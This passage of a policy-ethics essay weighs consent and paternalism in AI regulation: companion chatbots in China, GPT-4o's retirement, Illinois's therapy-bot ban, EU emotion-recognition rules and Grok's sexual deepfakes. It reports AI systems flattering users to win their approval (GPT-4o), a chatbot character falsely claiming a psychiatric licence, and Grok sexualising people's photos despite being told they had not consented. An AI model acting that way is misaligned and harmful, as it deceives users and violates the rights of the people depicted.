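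Many outsiders nevertheless saw the decision as a safety measure, because families had sued OpenAI over suicides and emotional dependence, but OpenAI never defended it as one. The announcement also promised a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". Taking a product from adults for their own sake is hard to reconcile with that principle, but dropping one because it costs more to maintain than it earns is not.

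GPT-4o's users had a weaker complaint than a patient whom the state forbids to buy a drug, because OpenAI chose to withdraw the model and no authority forced it to. A company may normally stop offering a product, just as the Right to Try Act lets a drug company refuse to supply a patient. But OpenAI had encouraged people to rely on the model, so it arguably owed them time to adjust, and it gave them two weeks.

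According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use GPT-4o through its API. On 11 March, less than a month after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the models it had improved in response to GPT-4o's fans.

### China's rules and the companies' response

China's cyberspace regulator and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless these do the same. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) lists addiction, privacy leaks, extremist ideas and harm to physical and mental health among the risks the regulators named.

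The rules allow companion chatbots for adults, and Article 6 encourages them for elderly people, according to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 8, a provider may not pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids companies to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and Article 19 requires an easy exit, so a companion may not keep talking to prevent a user from leaving.

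Companies went much further. Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao in June, as The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reported. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July. Doubao told its 382 million monthly users only that it was making "product function adjustments".

The fines seem too small to explain this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. But regulators can also order a company to stop the service, and the company can hardly tell what a phrase like "excessively catering to users" prohibits. A company whose chatbot has other uses may find it simpler to remove the companions. ByteDance stayed in the business, though, and directed users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters.

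Many users were distraught. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), she compares the loss to a separation forced by parents. Others deleted the apps in protest, tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from old chat logs, or urged people to call the authorities.

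Some Chinese users suspect that the government is restricting companion chatbots because it wants women to have more children. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any app that keeps women from giving birth "gets banned". She offered no evidence, and the rules don't mention births. If she were right, the policy would restrict women for the sake of the state's population targets, not their own good, so it wouldn't be paternalistic and neither Feinberg nor Conly would defend it.

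Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded Values and Procedural Defence"), compares China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. On Xin's reading, American law lets users decide how far an artificial relationship should go and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and the relationship as part of a wider social order. Illinois does not fit this contrast well, because its ban on AI therapy applies to every user and is stricter than anything the Chinese rules impose on companions for adults.

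### Whether users validly consent

The case for soft paternalism depends on whether users' acceptance counts as valid consent, which requires information, competence and voluntariness.

Most users know that they are talking to a machine, but that doesn't mean they know what it may do to them. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform for user-made chatbot characters. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the state alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years. When an investigator asked whether it had a Pennsylvania licence, it said yes and gave a false number. By then, the character had had over 45,000 interactions with users.

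The company answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. This is a good answer only if the chatbot doesn't contradict the disclaimer. A user who asks a direct question and gets a confident, specific but false reply has two conflicting statements from the same product, and may well believe the one that sounds like a doctor. The New York Senate took a similar view in May 2026, when it passed a bill under which notifying users that a chatbot isn't human would not release a company from liability. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval.

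Companies cannot yet tell new users how likely they are to become dependent, because nobody has good figures. As with the Abigail Alliance's patients, this alone does not invalidate consent if users know the odds are unknown, but few companion apps tell them.

Competence is the more serious problem for therapy bots, because the people who seek them out are often unwell. Most people with depression can still decide what to buy and whom to talk to, so an Illinois-style ban treats a large group as incompetent because of a small one. But someone planning suicide may be unable to weigh a chatbot's suggestions, so the state has a strong reason to require the company to interrupt the conversation. That person may have been competent to accept the product when they signed up, but that acceptance does not cover everything the chatbot might say during a later crisis.

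It is easier to show that people use companion chatbots voluntarily than critics sometimes assume. Nobody orders people to use one, as a boss might order an employee. A person may turn to a companion because therapy is too expensive or because they have no friends nearby, as Song did when she moved to Chengdu for her first job. But having few alternatives does not make a choice involuntary. If it did, a cancer patient with few treatment options could not consent to chemotherapy. Restricting companions because lonely people have few options would be a poor way to help them, since it would leave them with even fewer. Addiction is a better reason to doubt that use is voluntary, and it raises a problem that experimental drugs rarely do.

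### When the product creates the wish for it

When users protest the loss of a companion chatbot, they may show only that the company succeeded in designing it to be pleasant to return to. That possibility weakens the company's case if it cites the protests and hours of daily use as evidence that people value the chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate a chatbot higher when it agrees with them, so training on their ratings can produce a model that agrees with them more, and they would sincerely say they preferred it.

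There is also no good time to ask users for consent. On the first day, no attachment distorts their judgement, but they can't know how strong it will become. After a year they know, but they are too attached to judge it impartially.

Defenders of companion chatbots can reply that friends, novels and religions also shape what people want. Someone may love music only because they grew up among musicians, yet nobody thinks this love is fake or that the state may ignore it. If preferences counted only when nothing had shaped them, none would count. The defenders are right at least that an attachment is not discredited merely because a chatbot produced it.

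The way a companion chatbot works might justify restricting it. Friends get tired, disagree and have needs of their own, which limits how far a friendship can be arranged for one person's satisfaction. An author can't revise a novel in response to each reader's behavior. But a companion chatbot adjusts to each user, and its maker may earn more the longer the user stays. In Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student in Wuhan, said she had been spending several hundred yuan a month to unlock more advanced interactions.

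Religion is a harder comparison for those who would restrict companion chatbots. Some religious groups encourage dependence, collect members' money and weaken their ties to outsiders. Liberal states mostly let adults join these groups and intervene only against particular conduct, such as fraud, threats or preventing a member from leaving. Banning companion chatbots merely because users depend on them would be inconsistent with that approach. The same approach would still allow a ban on chatbot characters that lie about their qualifications or plead with users who try to log off. Those restrictions protect a right not to be deceived or manipulated, which users cannot have waived without knowing about the deception.

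A user's own view of the attachment should also matter. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished addicts who wish they were free of their craving from addicts who are content with it. Enoch's similar idea of non-alienation concerns whether people's lives fit their own deep commitments. Two women interviewed in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) illustrate the difference.

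One of them, a 24-year-old postgraduate called Li, talked to a character named Scaramouche for more than five hours a day. She credits him with pulling her out of self-doubt and teaching her not to mind when people are unkind. If her account is accurate, the attachment fits what she wants for herself, and the fact that it came from using a product is no reason to override it. Many people watch television for nearly as long each day, though five hours is a lot.

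The other, Chen, built a companion modelled on her ex-boyfriend from his voice recordings and details of his background, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. It became an addiction and made her cling to the past when she had hoped to move on. Yet she would gladly pay to have it back. The company could cite this as evidence of demand, although her own description is close to a complaint. Soft paternalism gives a reason to help her, for example with limits that she sets herself before the habit forms, but not a reason to take Scaramouche from Li.

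### Minors

Mill and Feinberg both excluded children from the right to take risks with their own lives. Feinberg also argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults must keep certain choices available until the child is old enough to make them. A chatbot habit formed at 13 that displaces friendships could close off some of those choices. The worry about products that shape preferences is therefore stronger for children, who have had less time to form other preferences.

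Under the Chinese rules, companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, even if a parent consents. Children under 14 may use other humanlike services only with the consent of a parent or guardian, who can therefore waive that protection on the child's behalf. Companies must also offer a mode for minors, with time limits and alerts to parents.

In January 2026, families and companies in the United States settled five lawsuits over chatbots that had allegedly contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the court filings alleged that the chatbots lacked age checks, did not notify parents and were designed in ways that fostered dependence. The settlements do not establish that the allegations were true. OpenAI now tries to predict which users are under 18, and the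 British government has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexualised or romantic companionship.

Age is a crude test of competence. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, criticises the rules for identifying vulnerable users by age alone and proposes considering their mental condition as well. This would protect a suicidal 30-year-old, whom an age limit misses. But it would also require companies to assess the mental health of everyone who logs on, and many users would object to this intrusion more than to the risk.

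Protecting minors also has drawbacks for them. A 16-year-old in Henan used Doubao's companions when he had problems and did not know whom to tell, until the feature closed. The rules would have let him keep a companion that wasn't a virtual partner or relative.

### Warnings, delays and age checks

The three restrictions differ in how well a milder measure would have protected users.

In Illinois, a warning alone would not be enough. People in a crisis may ignore it, and a character like Emilie can contradict it. An age check would not protect vulnerable adults, and a waiting period could harm somebody who needs help that night. But the state could have allowed chatbots that had passed a trial, provided staff monitored them as the Therabot researchers did. Some American states already run programmes that let AI help prescribe drugs under defined human supervision. The Illinois ban is easiest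 to justify against untested products that present themselves as therapists. When it stops an informed adult from using a tested product, the ban is hard paternalism, and the evidence so far does not support it.

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it in effect delayed the model's retirement by six months, though nobody knew at the time how long the delay would last. To protect users, the company could have kept the model only for adults who passed an age check, read a plain warning about its tendency to flatter, and chose a daily limit in advance. This would have restricted their choice only slightly. However, a warning might not have helped users who were already dependent, and a model that tends to agree with a delusional user is dangerous even if the user has signed an agreement accepting the risk.

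China's written rules already include most of the milder measures. Lin, the student in Wuhan, says that now seeing how long she has been chatting keeps her from losing track of time, but one satisfied user in a state newspaper is weak evidence that heavy users cut down. Some minors have got round the age checks. Other requirements burden users more. Under Article 13, a company that finds a user in mortal danger must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save a life, but it could also discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

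The closures caused the heaviest loss, and the rules did not require them. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, although many doubted that the copies would be the same. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should help people save their memories, move their characters and mourn. Article 16 entitles users to copy their chat history, but Qwen disabled its user-created companions on 10 July, five days before that right took effect, and warned users that they would lose access to their old conversations.

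## The EU ban on emotion recognition at work, which consent does not lift

Illinois does not let a client agree to therapy from an AI system, however well the client understands the system. The European Union (EU) takes the same approach to AI systems that infer workers' emotions. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids anyone to sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call-centre worker cannot give her employer permission to use software that detects anger in her voice, even if she is happy for it to be used.

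### What the ban covers

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes these guidelines as non-binding on its page *Prohibited practices*.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which means physical or behavioural signals such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of typing. The ban therefore covers software that infers a writer's mood from her keystrokes, but not software that infers it from the words of her email. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not use AI to infer from the smiles that they are happy.

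The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job interviews, probation periods and video meetings. But the ban protects only workers and students. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its staff. Similarly, someone may use an app that reads emotions to learn a language at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.

Both exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers uses such as certified medical devices for treatment and tools that help autistic employees, but not systems that look for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, but not property. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, for example, but may not use the results to assess their work. Systems that detect drowsy drivers need no exception, because the Act does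 not count tiredness as an emotion.

The Commission's discussion of this ban mentions workers' consent only in a footnote. Where an exception applies, data protection law also requires consent. Consent is therefore an extra condition the employer must meet, and it does not exempt the employer from the ban.

Personal training is the closest thing to an opt-in. The Commission would let call-centre workers practise with emotion recognition if the results never reach the human resources department and don't affect the working relationship. Workers may presumably decline such training, but the use is lawful because the results give the employer no power over them.

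### Enforcement by late 2026

A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far, enforcement has been much milder. The best-documented case concerns Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose plug-in reads workers' messages on Slack and Teams and estimates how stressed they are. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, an employer bought the plug-in and each worker decided whether to switch it on. The employer could not see individual results, but it could get a weekly report on the workers' overall stress once at least ten of them were using the plug-in.

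The authority warned Myndoor that giving employers these reports would probably break data protection law, because an employer might work out whom the figures described. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reported that the authority imposed no fine and did not find that a violation had already occurred. Only one company had received a report.

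The authority also cited Article 5(1)(f), although the plug-in analyses text, which the Commission's guidelines leave outside the ban. It may have been mistaken, but its decision suggests that national regulators could apply the ban more widely than the Commission does. The authority also relied on an Italian rule that has barred employers since 1970 from collecting information irrelevant to the job. It treated workers' emotional state as irrelevant.

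Elsewhere, enforcement is just beginning. Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for forbidden AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority was still reviewing a draft decree on the powers of the country's AI authorities (Garante Privacy, 2026). Outside the EU, California was moving towards a similar workplace ban in October (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026).

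### Where EU law lets consent count

EU law sometimes lets people consent to risky software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is explicit consent. A borrower, for example, may agree to let an algorithm alone decide on a loan, but the lender must still let them ask for a human to step in, explain their side and contest the decision.

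Recent changes have not removed the contrast. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but its draft kept explicit consent as an exception. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, until December 2027. The ban on emotion recognition still applies, according to *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*, an article on the Polish business site Forsal.pl.

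On paper, a job applicant can agree to let software reject her without human involvement, but not to let it judge whether she looked nervous in the interview. This is odd, because the rejection may matter far more to her. In practice the gap is smaller. Forsal.pl warns employers not to treat applicants' consent as a convenient solution, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse. Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* makes the same point about existing staff. A worker's consent can still count under the GDPR if she gave it freely, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act applies whether or not she did.

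Other bans in Article 5 do take consent into account. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that, for the bans on manipulative AI, the Commission treats free and informed consent as a sign of lawful persuasion. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that a newer ban on AI-generated intimate images, in force since 2 December 2026, applies only if the person shown has not explicitly consented. EU lawmakers could have written a similar exception for workers, so its absence needs a justification.

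### Unequal bargaining power

The official justification, in recital 44 of the Act's preamble, refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education. Suppose a manager asks call-centre staff to agree to voice analysis and sincerely tells them that it is voluntary. One of them has a contract coming up for renewal. She can't tell whether refusing would count against her, so she agrees. Because nobody has threatened her, she would have no threat to prove if she later claimed that her consent wasn't free.

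For much the same reason, English courts seldom hold that employees accepted the risks of dangerous work. But a court reviews one worker's situation afterwards, with evidence, while a regulator would have to judge thousands of near-identical signed consents. A flat rule avoids that problem by making the right non-waivable. The reason is practical, since some of the consent may well be genuine but nobody can reliably tell which.

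Critics can point out that the same worker accepted her wages and night shifts under the same pressure, and the law still enforces her contract. The law also sets minimum wages and safety standards that she cannot sign away, so the objection is not decisive. But it does show that unequal power isn't enough by itself to justify a ban. Supporters of the ban have to explain why emotion recognition should be treated like unsafe machinery, which she cannot agree to work with, rather than like night shifts, which she can agree to work.

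Unions create a more serious difficulty for the argument from unequal power. A strong union can reject voice analysis without any member risking her job. If it accepts the software in exchange for a shorter working week, its consent is about as free as consent between workers and an employer can be. However, the Act allows only for national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so a union presumably cannot waive the protection. The unequal power that makes one worker's consent insufficient does not explain why a strong union's consent should also be insufficient.

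### When one worker's consent harms another

A worker's consent can also leave her colleagues worse off. Suppose two equally good workers compete for the better shifts, and their employer invites each to let software score her mood. For each worker, the strain and lost privacy of being scored are as bad as losing €50 a month. If only one agrees, the employer rewards her with the better shifts, which makes her €80 better off and the other worker €80 worse off. If both agree, neither has an advantage.

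The table shows what one of the workers gains or loses, using these invented figures:

| Her choice | Her colleague refuses | Her colleague consents |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | €0 | −€80 |
| She consents | +€30 | −€50 |

She is €30 better off if she consents, whatever her colleague does. Her colleague is in the same position, so both consent and each loses €50, although both would have preferred that neither had consented. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has deceived or threatened the workers, and each has made a sensible choice.

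Refusing may also reveal what a worker hoped to hide. Suppose the software would score five workers' calmness at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each worker knows roughly how she would score, but the employer knows only the range. While everyone refuses, the employer assumes that each worker is average, at 50. The worker who would score 90 therefore consents, to show that she is above average. The average of the other four is 40, so the worker who would score 70 consents too, and the average of the remaining three drops to 30. This continues until only the worker who would score 10 still refuses, and the employer can infer her score from her refusal. Economists call this process unravelling. A ban stops it because, when no one is allowed to consent, the employer can't take a lack of consent as a sign that a worker has something to hide.

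Mill opposed coercing people for their own good, but even he took an argument of this kind seriously. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he considered factory workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day, but who could each earn more by working ten hours while the others worked nine. He thought they might need a law to help them act on their own judgement of their interests. Such a law would not be paternalistic in the sense he rejected.

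The strongest objection to the collective-action argument is the case of the worker who scores 90. Perhaps she is extremely patient with abusive callers, but her supervisor dislikes her accent and has never noticed her patience. A good score could win her a promotion even if all her colleagues also consent. She is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the ban makes her worse off.

She could add that workers outcompete each other all the time. A worker who takes an evening course also makes colleagues look worse, but nobody wants to ban evening courses. EU law also treats such competition inconsistently. It limits the average working week to 48 hours but lets member states allow individual workers to opt out.

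Unlike a mood score, an evening course makes the worker better at her job. A mood score helps only if it measures something relevant, and recital 44 raises serious concerns about the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If the scores are mostly noise, workers give up their privacy to compete on luck. The patient worker then cannot rely on the software to detect her patience, particularly if it also handles her accent badly.

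This reply depends on how well the systems work. If the software were accurate, the ban would protect the worker on 10 but disadvantage the worker on 90. The ban might still be fair, but the workers would no longer all want it.

### Dignity and the case of Manuel Wackenheim

The European Commission's guidelines also list human dignity among the rights that emotion recognition can intrude on. A worker can choose her words, but she has much less control over small movements of her face or a tremor in her voice. Software that interprets them may expose feelings she never chose to share. If it monitors her all day, she has to manage her feelings as well as do her job. Bouchagiar, in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, argues that people have a right to "opacity", which protects an inviolable inner life. He is writing about the police, but an employer's software can expose the same feelings.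 If people have this protection simply because they are human, perhaps they cannot waive it by consenting.

France applied this idea to Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who began appearing in "dwarf tossing" shows in 1991. Nightclub customers threw him short distances onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayors of two towns banned the shows. He challenged both bans and won in the lower courts, one of which found that the shows did not offend human dignity. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed both rulings. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor could ban the shows even without a particular local reason. The company that organised the shows gave them up, and Wackenheim lost his work.

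He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors an international treaty on civil and political rights. According to the Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), he argued that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The French government gave two defenses of the ban that are hard to reconcile. It claimed that the ban secured Wackenheim's own right to respect for his dignity, but also that it would be shocking to abandon the principle for the sake of his material interests, to the detriment of the community.

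If the ban protects Wackenheim's own dignity, the government has to explain why a mayor understands that dignity better than he does. If it protects the community's standards instead, his consent may well be irrelevant. But then the ban does not rest on any right of his, and he lost his income to protect those standards.

The Committee ruled for France. It had already declared most of his complaints inadmissible, so it considered only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It found that it did not, because they were the only people who could be thrown, and it accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, including human dignity. It did not decide whether a competent adult can ever waive a claim to dignified treatment.

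*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency, and stresses that Wackenheim himself, not the club owner, challenged the ban. His objection is strong because the authorities used the idea of dignity to overrule the person whose dignity they said they were protecting, and he had a serious view of his own about what dignity required. One could defend the ban by arguing that the shows encouraged audiences to mistreat other people with dwarfism, who had not agreed to anything, but that claim about harm to third parties would need evidence.

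The ban on emotion recognition usually burdens a worker much less, because she keeps her job. Still, she may sincerely prefer a machine's judgement to a hostile supervisor's, and telling her that this preference offends her own dignity is not persuasive.

Dignity also explains the wording of the law poorly. Customers have as much dignity as cashiers, yet the Act lets a supermarket use emotion recognition on customers. It also lets the police use it under certain conditions, although, as Bouchagiar points out, the European Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban on police use. Concern about employers' power explains these differences much better.

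### Workers who are well paid, well informed and free to leave

Suppose a bank wants to measure its bond traders' stress from their pulses and use the results to award bonuses. One trader earns a high salary, understands how the system works and could find another job within a month. Unequal bargaining power gives the EU almost no reason to disregard his consent. The dignity argument applies to him as much as to anyone else, but overruling someone in his position seems hardest to justify.

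The collective-action argument holds up best because the payoffs in the table do not depend on workers being poor, uninformed or afraid of dismissal. Traders competing for large bonuses may be under more pressure than cashiers to consent when their colleagues do.

His freedom to leave helps him only if some other bank does not measure pulses. Suppose a similar bank does not, and moving there would cost him €40 on the table's scale. If his colleagues have all consented, he would rather move than consent and lose €50. He avoids the monitoring but still loses €40 because of his colleagues' choices. His complaint disappears only if moving costs him nothing.

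So the argument for a restriction does not have to assume that workers are weak or confused. However, it does not establish a non-waivable right in the strict sense, because the trader can still waive his own claim to privacy. He cannot waive his colleagues' claim against being pushed into giving up their privacy, since a colleague who refuses is a third party to his agreement with the bank.

This reasoning supports a narrower rule than Article 5(1)(f). It justifies keeping the scores from employers, which is roughly what the Italian authority told Myndoor to do, but a trader could still monitor his own pulse. It gives little reason to override the consent of a small family firm's only employee, who has no colleagues to compete with, although the Act's ban covers her too.

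## Grok's sexual deepfakes and the rights of the people depicted

Strangers used Grok to digitally undress people in photographs without their permission. Those people had a more direct complaint than a worker who refuses mood scoring, who suffers only indirectly when her colleagues consent to it.

### What happened on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with an account on his social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that Grok gained the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025, and that a very large number of sexualised images of women and girls followed.

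The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". About 81 per cent of these people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2 per cent of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. These figures do not measure non-consensual nudity, because minimal attire includes swimwear and some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

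Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images produced by Grok at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents 230, so the estimate for children rests on only about 100 pictures, and sampling error could make it a fifth too high or too low. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "illegal". But even the low end of the estimate is more than 1,600 images a day.

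X first held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers. A few days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

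These measures did not solve the problem. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the Grok platform. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate Grok chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing any pornography.

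Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. According to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*, one difficulty is that the British rules were written for content that users post and do not clearly cover images that a platform's own software makes.

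The European Commission also investigated X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle was still treating that case as a test of the law. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* notes that the Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, but that fine came before the Grok scandal and was for other breaches, such as misleading users about verified accounts.

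### Whom the EU ban binds

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, at first thought existing law was enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Some members of the European Parliament disagreed. One of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi accepted that the harms were real but complained that lawmakers had rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding bans.

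The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, both in force since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, which no one's consent can make lawful, though there are exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

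A company may not offer a tool intended for either purpose. The provider of a general image tool breaks the law only if the tool's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Suitable safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. They must match the state of the art and account for predictable attempts to evade them, and the provider must respond when it learns that people are doing so. A single image that gets past the safeguards therefore does not prove a breach, but a company that ignores thousands of reports would struggle to defend itself.

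The ban also applies to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system in their work, but only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph for fun does not breach the AI Act, though he may well be committing a crime under national law. The ban therefore falls mainly on companies and does not cover many of the people who misuse their tools.

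Only the person depicted can consent to a sexual deepfake, and she must agree to the particular image. Posting a holiday photograph does not count as consent. A company that offers a tool for making nude images of consenting people must provide a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, because otherwise victims have to prove that they never gave it.

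The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the images that caused the outrage included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Grok could probably still make that picture without breaching the ban. Busch would have to rely on other laws, such as those protecting privacy or a person's image.

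### Rights as trumps

A government usually defends a policy by arguing that it makes the community better off overall, for instance by giving more people what they want. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a right trumps this kind of justification. If a woman has a right that nobody make sexual images of her without her consent, a government cannot justify allowing them merely by showing that this would please more people than it upsets.

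Dworkin described rights as trumps, but he accepted that a government may override a right to protect someone else's right, to prevent a catastrophe, or perhaps to gain a very large public benefit. An ordinary gain in overall satisfaction is not enough, because a right that could be overridden for every such gain would protect nobody.

Dworkin also argued that external preferences should not count. These concern what other people should get, while personal preferences concern what someone wants for their own life. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim and fifty want to see plays. Another twenty would use neither, but they vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by sixty votes to fifty. Dworkin thought this unfair to the theatregoers, who lose only because other people think swimmers deserve more.

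It is worse if the twenty vote for the pool because they despise theatregoers. Contempt for some residents then counts as a reason to give them less. The core of Dworkin's argument is that counting everybody's preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, but it stops doing so once it includes the preference that some people matter less.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's vote counts twice in such a case, since each of the twenty has one vote like everyone else. He was right, but this does not answer the worry about contempt, because a fair count can still produce a policy whose only justification is that many people look down on a minority.

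Some people who used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of women wanted to humiliate them. On Dworkin's view, that wish should be given no weight, however many users share it. But a user who simply wants an erotic picture has a personal preference, which Dworkin's argument does not exclude as easily.

If a picture of an invented adult would satisfy the user just as well, protecting real women deprives him of almost nothing. If he insists on a particular woman, he may be attracted to her without feeling any contempt, but he still wants to use her likeness in a way she has not allowed. The argument about external preferences discounts some of the demand for these images, but her right must justify refusing the rest.

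### Whether enough demand could outweigh the wrong

If we judged sexual deepfakes by adding up the pleasure and harm they cause, a woman would lose her protection once enough people wanted to see her naked, and famous women would have the least protection. For example, if each viewer gains one unit of pleasure and the woman depicted loses 1,000 units, the image does more good than harm once it has more than 1,000 viewers.

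That result is a strong reason to reject the calculation. However many viewers there are, each gets only entertainment, and the woman still bears the whole loss. A serious enough need might change the answer, as in Thomson's example of the life-saving drug.

The EU rules contain such an exception for doctors, who may use AI to produce a nude image of an unconscious patient if they need it for diagnosis or treatment. The image serves the patient's own medical interests rather than an audience, so the exception doesn't show that demand can outweigh the patient's right.

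The images that Grok posted in public cannot be excused on the grounds that a picture kept on one person's computer harms nobody. Even a private deepfake exposes the woman it depicts to a risk she never accepted, because the file can leak and is realistic enough that people who see it may believe it. If the file could never leak, the objection would have to rest on her control over her own likeness. That is more controversial, because people do not normally think that a private fantasy violates anyone's rights.

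### Why restrict the tool when users commit the wrong

X first answered that the users who ask for illegal images are responsible for them. They are, but X may be responsible too, just as a print shop that forges a document at a customer's request may share the blame with the customer.

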